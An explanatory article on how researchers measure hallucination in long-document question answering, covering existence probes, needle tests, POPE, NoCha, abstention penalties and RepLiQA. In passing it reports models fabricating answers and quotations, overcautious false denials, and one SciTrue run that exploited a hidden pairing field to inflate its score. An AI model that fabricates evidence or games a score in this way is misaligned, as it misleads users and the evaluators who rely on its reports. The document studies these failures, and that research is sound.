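# Measuring hallucination in long-context question answering, including existence questions

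## What a long-document hallucination test measures

In long-context question answering, a language model hallucinates when it gives an answer that the supplied document does not support. It might cite a clause that is not in a contract or describe a scene that is not in a novel. Researchers measure how often this happens by asking the model questions whose correct answers they already know. Existence questions, whose correct answers depend on whether a named thing is in the text, test for hallucination most directly.

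A model's context is the text it receives along with a question. Developers measure its length in tokens, the word fragments into which a model splits text. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of errors in machine-written summaries, uses a conversion of about 1.3 tokens per English word. At that rate, 128,000 tokens, a common size for long-context tests, is just under 100,000 words. The count also depends on the model. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) reports that one Tamil document came to 42,124 tokens for Google's Gemini and 103,990 for Qwen, a Chinese model family.

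Bao and colleagues distinguish two senses of "hallucination". A statement can be false about the world, or it can lack support in the text the model was supposed to work from. Long-document tests measure the second sense. If a passage describes water as having a smell, the answer "water is odorless" is true but is still a hallucination in this sense. Yan gives a practical reason for measuring this in *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems*. A contract may define a term in an unusual way, and a patient's instructions may depart from the standard guideline, so the reader needs what is in the document rather than what is generally true.

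Some unsupported statements are harmless. Bao and colleagues had their annotators label such statements "benign" when they are common knowledge and a reader might welcome them. Fewer additions are harmless in an answer about a lease, because a deposit that is typical for the city, however plausible, is not a term of that particular tenancy.

### Three ways to ask about a missing clause

Suppose a tenant's lease file has 400 passages: the lease, two renewals, the building rules and several years of letters. No passage is about pets. To test how a model responds to the missing clause, a tester can word the question in at least three ways.

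The simplest existence question asks whether a document mentions something, such as "Does the lease mention a pet deposit?" If the lease has no pet clause, the correct answer is no, and a computer can grade it. The verb matters, because the same lease would not settle "Does the tenant owe a pet deposit?" A separate agreement might require one. *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021) reports this problem in two existing sets of yes-or-no questions. Its annotators marked 13% of the questions from one set and 9% from the other as unanswerable, although every question was already labeled yes or no. One of them was whether US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, and its passage did not mention Australia.

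The question "How much is the pet deposit?" presupposes that there is one. If the lease doesn't mention one, the model has to reject the premise to answer correctly, though nothing in the wording shows that it is false. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) lists false-premise questions among the kinds of unanswerable question found in real search queries. Yan suggests including some in any test set, such as a question about the penalty for trademark infringement in a residential lease. That example is so far-fetched that the false premise is easy to spot. A pet deposit question is a better test because a tenant has good reason to expect the clause, and people do ask such questions in earnest. For *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts reviewed 573 questions that privacy policies had left unanswered. Of the relevant, well-formed ones, 95.7% concerned something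 that one could reasonably expect a privacy policy to cover.

The third form asks the model to judge a claim, such as "The pet deposit is $400: true, false or not mentioned?" If the lease sets the deposit at $250, the claim is false. If the lease has no pet clause, the correct answer is "not mentioned", and a model that answers "false" wrongly implies that the lease covers pet deposits. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) used the same three-way choice on 607 non-disclosure agreements, checking each one against a fixed list of 17 statements. Those contracts averaged only about 2,250 tokens, so the paper is a precedent for the labels in long-document tests but not for their difficulty.

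### Four outcomes and two errors

All three forms have the same four possible outcomes, because the thing is either in the text or not, and the model either says it is there or says it is not. Naming a sum in reply to "How much is the pet deposit?" counts as saying it is there.

| | Model affirms it | Model denies it |
|---|---|---|
| **In the text** | Correct about its presence | False denial |
| **Not in the text** | Fabrication | Correct denial |

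A fabrication might lead the tenant to pay a deposit that nobody agreed to, while a false denial might lead the tenant to miss one that is due. Yan calls these errors false positives and false negatives, and attributes false negatives to poor retrieval or to the limits of a model's attention over a large context.

The two errors need separate rates because a model that answered "not in the lease" to every question would never fabricate but would be useless. The fabrication rate is the share of absence probes (questions about something known not to be in the text) that the model answers as if the thing were there. Grounding accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right when the answer is in the text. It covers more than existence, so a model that finds a $250 deposit clause but reports $400 gets the question wrong. Abstentions such as "I don't know" fit neither column of the table,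 so testers have to decide how to count them before they can combine the outcomes into a single score.

### Why absence is harder to establish than presence

One passage is enough to prove that something is in a document. If a renewal letter sets a pet deposit, the model can quote the sentence and the tenant can quickly check it. No single passage can show that a clause is missing, because that depends on the whole document. ContractNLI, by Koreeda and Manning, required supporting sentences for every statement that a contract entailed or contradicted, but defined no evidence for statements labelled "not mentioned" because there was no passage to cite.

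Test writers face the same problem. Before using the pet deposit as an absence probe, they must be sure that no passage covers it under another name, such as an "animal surcharge" in the building rules. If one does, the test will count a correct answer as a fabrication.

Length makes matters worse for the model. Suppose it goes through the file passage by passage, and suppose each irrelevant passage has a small chance *p* of passing for the clause in question. A paragraph about the security deposit might do it. The chance of getting past one passage without such a mistake is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting past *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*, provided the mistakes are independent, and so the chance of at least one false match, and with it a false yes, is

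1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

When *p* is 0.0005, the model gives a false yes about 3% of the time on 64 passages. On the full file of 400 passages, it gives one about 18% of the time, though it is no worse at judging any single passage.

This formula is only an illustration. Real systems take in the context as a whole, and the independence assumption is doubtful. If the same security-deposit paragraph recurs in each renewal, it will probably mislead the model every time or not at all, which makes the overall risk lower than the formula gives. A file full of near-matches would raise *p*. Still, the arithmetic explains why a fabrication rate measured on short texts may not hold for long ones. It also shows that when a question asks about something that is present, a false match can produce the right "yes" for the wrong reason, which a yes-or-no score will not detect.

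### Needle-in-a-haystack tests

The best-known long-context test, needle-in-a-haystack, includes only questions about things that are in the text. Gregory Kamradt published it in 2023. According to LOOM-Scope's *NIAH* page, part of the documentation for a testing toolkit, the tester places a random fact (the needle) in a long filler text (the haystack), asks the model to retrieve it, and repeats this at different needle depths and haystack lengths. In a widely used version, the needle is a sentence recommending a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park, and the filler comes from essays by the investor Paul Graham. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) used that version to check whether extra training on longer texts had worked. The final model found the sentence at every depth in contexts of up to 34,000 tokens.

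*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is a harder set of 13 synthetic tasks built around the same idea. Its needles assign a "special magic number" to a keyword, and the model has to return the number for the keyword in the question. Nearly all of the 17 models tested were close to perfect with a single needle. Scores fell with distractors, meaning text that resembles what the question is about without answering it. When the researchers filled the whole context with needles for other keywords, Yi-34B's score fell by about 40 points at 256,000 tokens, and it often returned a number that belonged to the wrong keyword. Mistaken matches therefore become more common as similar passages are added. The result is not a fabrication rate, because the right number was always in the text.

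Such tests generally don't measure whether a model makes up an answer when the text contains none. Two models that find every needle both score 100%, even if one would reply that the text contains no such number when asked for one that nobody planted, and the other would make up seven digits. The test never includes that question, so the bottom row of the table of outcomes stays empty. In RULER's prompts, Hsieh and colleagues also wrote the start of the reply themselves to keep models from refusing, leaving only the number to fill in. This is a sensible way to measure retrieval, but it removes the most natural place for a model to reply that the number doesn't exist.

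Kim and colleagues extended RULER to 26 languages and added a sentence to the needle prompts telling models to answer "none" if no such number exists. At 128,000 tokens, this lowered accuracy by 32% even on the simplest task, where the needle was always present. (Their text reports this as a result across models, but the title of the plot behind it names only OpenAI's o3-mini.) Many of the new errors were false denials, in which models answered "none" although the number was there. The researchers suspect that the added sentence makes models overcautious, or that the models had practised on needle tests without a "none" option. They also tested contexts with four needles, none of which matched the question. Models often answered with one of the four numbers, which is a fabrication, and neither this error nor the false denials could have shown up in the original test.

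Earlier research on short texts addressed the same gap. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) argued that when every question has an answer in the paragraph, a system can pick the phrase that looks most related without checking that the text supports it. Their dataset, SQuAD 2.0, added 53,775 unanswerable questions to an existing reading test, each written so that the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. About half of the wrong answers that systems gave to these questions were exactly those phrases. It was also hard to confirm that even a single paragraph contained no answer. When the researchers rechecked 100 questions labeled unanswerable, they found that seven had answers.

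### The five tasks of HELM Long Context

*HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), a prominent leaderboard from Stanford, is an easy place to check how far long-document testing has applied this lesson. It took five tasks from existing benchmarks and ran 100 examples of each on models from five companies. It capped inputs at 128,000 tokens but counted them by splitting the text at spaces, so the longest inputs are nearer 165,000 tokens by the usual conversion.

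Two of the tasks come from RULER and hide the paragraphs needed for an answer among unrelated ones. One draws on SQuAD, which added unanswerable questions in 2018, but Hsieh and colleagues' recipe always inserts the paragraphs that contain the answer. The prompt also tells the model to give only the answer "and do not output any other words", which does little to encourage it to report that something is missing. A sample prompt for the other task numbers its passages up to 1,390. With the one-in-two-thousand chance used above, that many passages would produce a false yes about half the time, so absence probes would be especially informative on these inputs.

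The next two tasks use whole novels and come from *∞Bench* (2024), which changed the names of main characters to make recall from training less useful. In one, the model chooses among four answers to a question about the plot. The sample question asks which dinosaur attacked a character, and all four options are dinosaurs, so the model cannot answer that the novel does not settle the question. In the other, the model summarises the novel. It could well invent events, but the score measures overlap in wording with a reference summary, which does not distinguish an invented scene from a true one described in different words.

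The last task gives the model a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, such as for a riddle about cars, and gets a different answer each time. The model has to begin its reply with a given string of random characters and then reproduce one of those answers, such as the sixth riddle. The score is the reply's similarity to that riddle, or zero if the reply omits the string.

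Mai and Attia describe no absence probe in any of the five tasks. Their leaderboard measures, as intended, how well models find and use what is in a long text, so readers cannot work out a fabrication rate from it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 led the SQuAD task with 0.88, but the remaining 12% could be answers taken from distractors, answers recalled from training or false denials, and the string-matching score does not distinguish between them. NoCha, one of the benchmarks that Mai and Attia name as useful for future evaluations, does put false statements to the model, in a true-or-false test on recently published books.

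## Balanced yes-or-no tests: POPE and NoCha

A balanced yes-or-no test has equal numbers of questions whose answers are yes and no, so a model that always gives the same answer gets only half of them right. POPE uses this design to test whether models can tell if an object is in an image. NoCha uses it with whole novels, to test whether models can tell if a statement about the book is true.

### POPE's three ways of choosing absent objects

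*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) examines how often models that read images describe objects that are not there. The existing method was to request a caption and count the wrong objects in it, but the count depended heavily on the wording of the request. In captions by LLaVA, one of five models tested, 10.5% of the objects were wrong when the prompt was for a short caption, and 18.8% when it was for a brief description.

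Their alternative, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation (POPE), asks about one object at a time, with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The researchers took 500 photographs from COCO, a collection in which people had labeled the objects, and wrote six questions for each. Three were about objects in the photograph and three about objects missing from it, so the right answer was "yes" half the time.

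POPE has three versions, which differ in how they choose the absent objects. The random version uses any object the photograph lacks. The popular version uses the missing objects that are most common in the collection. The adversarial version uses missing objects that usually appear alongside the ones in the photograph, such as a mouse when there is a laptop and a keyboard. The last two target a pattern Li and colleagues had found in the captions, where about half of the invented objects were among the ten most common in COCO.

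The table gives the share of questions to which each model answered "yes". A perfect model would be at 50% throughout.

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| LLaVA | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 55% | 64% | 67% |
| InstructBLIP | 55% | 63% | 69% |

Three of the five models said "yes" to nearly everything, a tendency known as yes-bias. F1, the main score Li and colleagues chose, partly hides this bias. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). On a balanced test, always answering "yes" gives a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 67. Coin-flipping gives 50, and always answering "no" gives zero. MultiModal-GPT scored 67, which a model could get by always answering "yes" without looking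 at the pictures.

This also weakens one argument for POPE, that its results depend little on how the question is worded. Li and colleagues reported that LLaVA's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.78 points over four wordings, against 3.22 for the caption method. But a model that says "yes" at least 95% of the time will have an F1 close to 67 whatever the wording.

### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and sensitivity

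The hit rate and the false-alarm rate describe the answers better than F1 does. The hit rate is the share of present things the model says "yes" to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of absent things it says "yes" to. On an existence test, the false-alarm rate is the fabrication rate. Li and colleagues did not report false-alarm rates, but readers can calculate them from the published results. On a balanced test, the overall share of "yes" answers is the average of the two rates, so the false-alarm rate is twice that share minus the hit rate.

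For InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, this gives a false-alarm rate of 16% in the random version, 31% in the popular one and 45% in the adversarial one. Its hit rate stayed between 93% and 94%. On the same photographs, it fabricated almost three times as often when the absent objects were plausible, so a fabrication rate means little unless the tester also says how they chose the absent things.

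A model with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 20% correctly answers 95% of the questions about present things and 80% of those about absent things, so its accuracy on a balanced test is 87.5%. That accuracy depends on both how well the model tells present from absent and how readily it says "yes". Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgments of this kind, separates the two. It assumes that each question leaves an impression of some strength, and that the answer is "yes" when the impression passes a cutoff. The impressions form two bell curves, one for absent things and one, further up the scale, for present things. Lowering the cutoff raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but doesn't move the curves.

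Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0. In the example, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.20) is −0.84, which makes d′ about 2.5. A model that could not tell present items from absent ones would have a d′ of 0, whatever its bias.

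The choice of measure can considerably change how two models compare. On POPE's random version, LLaVA had an accuracy of 54% and MiniGPT-4 had 78%, yet d′ is a little over 1.5 for both. LLaVA answered "yes" for 99.8% of present objects and 91% of absent ones, while MiniGPT-4 did so for 83% and 27%. Judged by d′, the two models distinguished present from absent objects about equally well, but LLaVA was much more inclined to answer "yes".

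That reading is unreliable because LLaVA missed only three of 1,500 present objects. If it had missed only one, its d′ would be about 1.9. The formula also assumes both curves have the same spread, and a single pair of rates is not enough to check this. It is safer to report the two rates and treat d′ as a supplement.

### Base rates

Neither rate depends on how many of the things asked about are present, but the reliability of a "yes" does. Suppose a property manager asks the example model 2,000 existence questions, and only 5% are about something in the files.

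| | Balanced test | 5% present |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about present things | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct "yes" answers (95%) | 950 | 95 |
| Questions about absent things | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| False "yes" answers (20%) | 200 | 380 |
| Share of "yes" answers that are right | 83% | 20% |

In the manager's files, only one in five of the model's "yes" answers is correct, though the model is no worse than it was on the test. Its "no" answers are very reliable, with 1,520 correct and only five wrong. The overall accuracy of 81% doesn't show either fact, and a model that always answered "no" would score higher, at 95%.

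Some tests therefore use other proportions. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still uses POPE but adds a set of 9,000 questions with three absent objects for every present one. Always answering "no" would score 75% on that set and 100% on a test with only absent things, such as HALC-Bench. Whatever the mix, a reader who has both rates can work out how far to trust a "yes" at the base rate they expect.

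### From pictures to documents

POPE's scoring works for text as well as pictures, since it requires only a source, a list of what is in it and a supply of plausible things that are not. *H-POPE* (2024) extended the questions from objects to their attributes, and a question about a document, such as "Does the lease mention a pet deposit?", has the same form. The ways of choosing absent items also work for documents. For a lease, a random absent item might be a trademark clause. A popular one would be a clause that most leases have but this one lacks. An adversarial one would be a missing clause that usually accompanies others in the lease, such as a pet deposit when the lease already includes a security deposit and a cleaning fee.

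Li and colleagues checked whether models' yes-or-no answers matched what they wrote in captions without being asked about specific objects. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, while MiniGPT-4 mentioned five of the 1,445 it had denied. MiniGPT-4 was less consistent in the other direction, denying 73 of the 1,034 objects in its captions. The same check would be worth doing with documents, since a model might deny that a lease mentions a pet deposit and then include one in a summary.

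The list of what is present is the hardest part to transfer. COCO's annotators looked for only 80 kinds of object and still made mistakes, so POPE can count a correct "yes" as a fabrication. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) relabeled the benchmark's images and found that the errors were unevenly spread over its subsets and that correcting them changed the ranking of models.

As models improve, these errors make up more of what the test measures. *DASH* (2025) reports that most models now give few false positives on POPE. It proposes a harder balanced set of photographs that had already misled other models, and two people confirmed that each object was absent.

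Human checkers are also known to tend toward yes, accepting a suggested label when they are unsure. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) corrects for this bias in relabeling COCO and three other collections. A checker can overlook far more in a 400-passage lease file than in a photograph, and the file has no equivalent of COCO's fixed list of 80 object types to look for.

### NoCha's paired claims

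NoCha deals with yes-bias in its scoring. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) had 23 readers write pairs of statements about novels they had read, one true and one false, that differed as little as possible. They collected 1,001 pairs about 67 books averaging about 127,000 tokens. All but four of the books came out in 2023 or 2024, so that models would have to rely on the text rather than on recall from training.

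NoCha's project page gives an example pair of statements about Robert Jackson Bennett's *The Tainted Cup*. The true statement is that a character called Nusis cannot work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false one is that Nusis can. The model receives the whole book with one of the statements, explains its reasoning in a paragraph and answers TRUE or FALSE. It judges the other statement separately and gets credit only if both answers are right.

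Scoring by pairs penalizes a bias toward one answer. Suppose a model ignores the book and says "true" with probability *q*. It judges the true statement correctly with probability *q* and the false one with probability 1 − *q*, so it gets both right in a share *q*(1 − *q*) of the pairs. That share is at most 25%, for a coin flip, and is zero for a model that always says "true". The small open model Gemma-10M, given a simplified prompt, judged 78% of the true statements correctly but only 19% of the false ones. Its average over single statements was 48%, close to what guessing would give, but it got only 7.5% of the pairs right.

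Pair scores are also lower than ordinary accuracy for good models. If the example model with rates of 95% and 20% made its errors independently, it would get 76% of pairs right (0.95 × 0.80), compared with 87.5% of single questions.

The method works only if the model cannot identify which statements are paired. *SciTrue* (2026), which presents a system for checking paired scientific claims, describes an early run that seemed to get 99.4% of pairs right. The program had used a hidden field linking the claims in each pair and forced their verdicts to differ. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 69.9% of pairs right on the same task, with an F1 of 84.5.

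A pair score does not show whether a model tends to answer "true" or "false". Claude 3 Opus judged both statements correctly in 49% of NoCha's pairs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 41%. Opus was right on 82% of true statements and 65% of false ones, while Sonnet was right on 55% of true statements and 84% of false ones. Karpinska and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on true and false statements separately.

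### Why a NoCha error is not always a fabrication

NoCha's statements cover motives, causes and relationships as well as whether something is in the book, and checking them often means combining distant scenes. Readers who examined 121 of the pairs judged that 48% needed reasoning over the whole book and that only 12% could be checked from one or two sentences. The commercial models averaged 42% on the whole-book pairs and 60% on the one-or-two-sentence pairs. A model may therefore give a wrong verdict without inventing anything, for example by misjudging why a character apologized.

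The test also offers no "not mentioned" option, so a model must answer "true" or "false" even when it lacks the evidence to decide. In one experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o only the five excerpts that a keyword search ranked highest, instead of the whole book. It got 90% of false statements right but only 34% of true ones, compared with 76% and 78% respectively when it had the whole book. With most of the evidence missing, it usually answered "false". Many of these errors resemble false denials in existence questions, and a three-way choice would have let the model say that the excerpts did not contain enough evidence.

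A model can also give a correct verdict but fabricate its evidence. GPT-4o rightly rejected a statement about whom a character called for help with disposing of a body, but supported its answer with a quotation, about an attempted strangling, that does not appear in the novel. Three of the researchers checked explanations for seven books they had read. When the verdict was right, the explanation was still wrong 17% of the time for Claude 3 Opus, 22% for GPT-4o and 66% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

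### NoCha results from 2024 to 2026

GPT-4o had the best score in the original paper, getting 55.8% of pairs right, and no open model did better than chance. Human readers agreed with 97.4% of the labels for single statements. If their disagreements were independent, they would have agreed with both labels in about 95% of pairs, almost 40 points above GPT-4o's score.

Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) report in *CLIPPER* that OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest NoCha score as of February 2025, with 67.4% of pairs correct. They also trained small open models on 16,000 machine-written claims about older novels, which raised the score of one version of Llama from 16.5% to 32.2%. Scores from different dates may not cover the same pairs, because the project's page, *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, records the addition of 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024.

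The newest scores date from August 2026 and are for small models. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report 64.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60.4% for GPT-5 nano in *ClueWeaver*. They appear to have graded each statement separately, which makes chance 50%, so these figures cannot be compared with o1-preview's. If errors were independent, a model that judged 64.9% of statements correctly would get both statements right in about 42% of pairs. The researchers also cut inputs to about 127,000 tokens. Because NoCha's maintainers publish only a small sample, from public-domain books, the test probably used old novels that the models could partly recall from training. These scores are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would do.

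*Narrative World Model* (July 2026) used a different test on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The model answered all 176 questions about long fiction correctly when it received only the chapters with the evidence, about 14,000 tokens. When it received all the earlier chapters, typically 80,000 tokens, its accuracy was not statistically significantly better than with passages chosen by a retrieval system, which had led to 18 errors. The added text evidently still caused mistakes, though the effect was much smaller than in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus's NoCha score fell by as much as 44.5 points if it received a whole story collection instead of the one relevant story.

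### Scoring "I don't know"

POPE and NoCha both require one of two answers, but models sometimes give neither. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to process many of NoCha's books, probably for copyright reasons, and Karpinska and colleagues left the pairs about those books out of its score of 48%. If they had counted those pairs as wrong, the score would have been about 25%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, that the usual way of scoring benchmarks encourages hallucination. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no points for "I don't know". A model therefore scores best by always guessing, since a guess might earn a point. They propose taking points off for wrong answers, as some examinations do, and stating this rule in the question.

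The size of the penalty follows from the confidence at which one wants the model to start answering. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*).

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To place the break-even point at a chosen confidence *t*, set *t* = *k*/(1 + *k*) and solve for *k*:

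*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Suppose a model is 70% sure that a lease sets the pet deposit at $250. If it answers, it gains 0.4 points on average with a threshold of 50% but loses 0.2 with a threshold of 75%, so it should abstain in the second case.

On an absence probe, which asks about something the document doesn't contain, "The lease does not mention a pet deposit" is the correct answer, so a grader that treats it as an abstention will give correct denials no credit. On a yes-or-no question, one of the two answers is always at least 50% likely, so abstaining can be worthwhile only if the confidence threshold is above 50%.

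The best response also depends on the base rate. On the balanced test, when the example model leans toward "yes", the thing is present 83% of the time, which is enough to answer "yes" at a 75% threshold. In the property manager's files, the thing is present in only 20% of such cases, so the model should answer "no", which would be right 80% of the time.

One objection is that any threshold is arbitrary, because the right penalty depends on the harm a mistake would do, which differs between a lease and a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues accept this but reply that a stated threshold is at least fair, because a model can adjust to it, and one model could then be the best at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often may win under one penalty and a model that usually answers may win under another. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that search documents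 before answering, withholds the scoring rule from them to measure how readily the products abstain as sold. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, equivalent to an 80% threshold.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages over all thresholds instead of choosing one. The model states its confidence *p*, and the scorer treats it as answering at every threshold *t* below *p*. Multiplying the scores at each threshold by 1 − *t* changes no decision and makes a right answer worth 1 − *t* and a wrong one −*t*. Averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer then scores *p* − *p*²/2 and a wrong one −*p*²/2. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − *p*)² and −*p*², which is one point for being right minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). That squared gap is the Brier score, long used to grade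 weather forecasts, and a model does best on average by stating its true confidence.

However, models may not know how likely they are to be right. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they systematically overestimate it, and answers they give a 90% probability are right much less often than that. An overconfident model will keep answering when it should abstain, so announcing a penalty may not change its behavior much. This is a stronger objection to using the penalty to reduce hallucination than to using it to measure hallucination, since an overconfident model will still lose points. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking for overconfidence by comparing a model's accuracy and error rates at several thresholds.

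They also concede that three categories are crude. Their rule penalizes misreading a $250 deposit as $260 as heavily as inventing the whole clause, and a hedged answer doesn't fit neatly into any category. They argue that a scheme with right, wrong and "I don't know" is still better than one with only right and wrong.

A test can also report the shares of right, wrong and declined answers and let readers choose the penalty for wrong ones. *AusClinBench* (2026) does this for 28 models on questions about Australian clinical policy. GPT-6 Astra Pro was right on 92.7% of questions, wrong on 6.6% and declined 0.7%. Claude Haiku 5.5 was right on 54.8%, wrong on 24.8% and declined 20.4%, though an unrecorded prompt may have affected how often it declined. Haiku gave fewer wrong answers than ten models with higher accuracy. At a 75% threshold, where each wrong answer loses 3 points, GPT-6 Astra Pro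 would earn 73 points per 100 questions. Haiku would lose about 20, so it would have scored better by declining every question.

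## Telling recall from lookup: RepLiQA and edited documents

A model can correctly answer a question about a document without using the document. Suppose a tester supplies *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and asks whether the text mentions a cat that vanishes. The model may answer "yes" by using the supplied text (lookup) or by drawing on copies and summaries of the book in its training data (recall). Both answers are scored as correct, but recall doesn't help with a document that wasn't in the training data, such as a tenant's lease file.

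If the tester first deletes every passage about the cat and the model still says "yes", that answer cannot have come from the supplied text. The table compares this case with three others, using the same question about *Alice* and about an unpublished story.

| | Known from training (*Alice*) | Not known from training (unpublished story) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cat in the supplied text** | "Yes" may be lookup or recall. "No" is a false denial. | "Yes" points to lookup. "No" is a false denial. |
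| **Cat not in the supplied text** | "Yes" is a fabrication that points to recall. "No" agrees with the text, against what the model knows. | "Yes" is a fabrication with no memory behind it. "No" is correct. |

Rates over many questions are better evidence than a single answer, because a model with a yes-bias would answer "yes" in all four cases. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 30% of questions about facts deleted from famous books, and to 10% of questions about equally plausible things missing from unpublished stories. The model can't recall the unpublished stories, so the 10% measures its general tendency to answer "yes", and the other 20 percentage points are probably due to recall.

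Asking for a detail gives stronger evidence of recall, because a model that has only the edited text is unlikely to guess that the missing animal is called the Cheshire Cat. The deletion has to be thorough. If the tester removes every sentence that names the cat but leaves the executioner's complaint that he cannot behead a head without a body, a careful reader could still work out that something strange had appeared.

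### Closed-book accuracy and the gain from the document

The simplest control is to ask the questions without the document. The share the model then answers correctly is its closed-book accuracy. Subtracting this from its open-book accuracy, the share it answers correctly with the document, gives the gain from adding the document.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) reports accuracy on 1,294 questions with and without a page that answers each one. The page raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 88 points on questions about recent news, from 9% to 97%, but by only 29 points on questions about Olympic records, from 63% to 92%. Recall could account for about two-thirds of the correct answers about records given with the page.

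A small gain does not always mean that a model reads badly, because a model that already knows most of the answers has little left to gain. Dividing the gain by the room for improvement allows for this:

(open-book accuracy − closed-book accuracy) / (1 − closed-book accuracy)

The share of the possible gain achieved was 97% for news and 79% for records. On questions about drug doses, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 58% to 86%, only 68% of the possible gain. If it kept the answers it already had right, it still got about a third of the other doses wrong when given pages that stated them.

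High closed-book accuracy can be a sign of contamination, meaning that a test's questions or documents were in the training data. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removed the documents from three existing long-document tests. GPT-4o still gave the exact reference answer to 41% of the questions in HotpotQA, which uses Wikipedia articles, and to 27% of those in MuSiQue. Such scores don't prove that a model saw the test itself, because it could have learned the same facts elsewhere. Either way, a correct answer to one of these questions doesn't show that the model used the document.

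Closed-book accuracy may differ from the share of answers a model recalls when it has the document. The model may look up an answer it could have recalled, or it may recall an answer it missed in the closed-book test because a name or date in the passage served as a cue. To tell recall from lookup, testers have to control what the document contains.

### RepLiQA's invented documents

One solution is to write documents about things that don't exist. For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) commissioned 17,954 such documents through a data company, which assigned 80 to 90 writers in India. Each writer took one of 17 topics, such as company policies or regional folklore, and invented people, places and events, often using random name generators. In one document, ransomware hits a fictional Greenfield University. Each document has five questions, for a total of 89,770 question-answer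 pairs.

The question writers saw only an automatic summary of each document, so some of their questions asked for details that the document did not contain. Other annotators then read the document and either answered each question, copying out the supporting paragraph, or marked it unanswerable. They marked about 21% of the questions unanswerable in each of the five parts of the dataset (20.6% to 21.0%).

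This is closer to ordinary use than the deliberately unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. People often ask about a document because they haven't read it. But nobody controlled how plausible the missing details were, and the company didn't keep the summaries, so other researchers cannot see what prompted a question.

Monteiro and colleagues tested 18 models with the documents and six of them without. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with matching Wikipedia pages. The table gives the percentage of the reference answer's words that appeared in the model's reply. (The paper calls this measure recall, which is unrelated to recall from training.)

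| Model | TriviaQA, with document | TriviaQA, without | RepLiQA, with document | RepLiQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87 | 93 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81 | 83 | 59 | 35 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87 | 86 | 56 | 17 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71 | 61 | 55 | 19 |
| Mistral Large | 87 | 88 | 72 | 27 |
| Mistral Small | 84 | 81 | 64 | 23 |

On TriviaQA, three of the six models did better without the document, so a good score there is hardly evidence of reading. On RepLiQA, every model did far worse without it. (The closed-book figures for RepLiQA leave out the unanswerable questions and the open-book ones may not, so the gains are approximate.)

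The closed-book scores on RepLiQA are above zero mainly because a long guess can share words with the right answer. Fewer than 1% of the closed-book replies matched the reference answer exactly. Some questions can also be answered without the document, even though its contents are invented. One mentions an award for the most pogo-stick jumps in a minute and asks what act the winner performed, which gives away the answer. Another asks what a banshee is an omen of, which a model can answer from real folklore.

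Among all 18 models, scores with the document ranged from 46% for Command R+ to 72% for Mistral Large. The ranking partly reflects how much a model writes. WizardLM 2 7B included 66% of the reference words, more than GPT-4o, but only 16% of the words in its replies matched the reference. On F1, which penalizes extra words, GPT-4o came first with 62, Mistral Large scored 46 and WizardLM 2 7B scored 24.

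For the unanswerable questions, the prompt included an instruction to reply "UNANSWERABLE" when the model had no answer. All six models tested gave this reply more often with a document than without one, but they still tended to make up answers.

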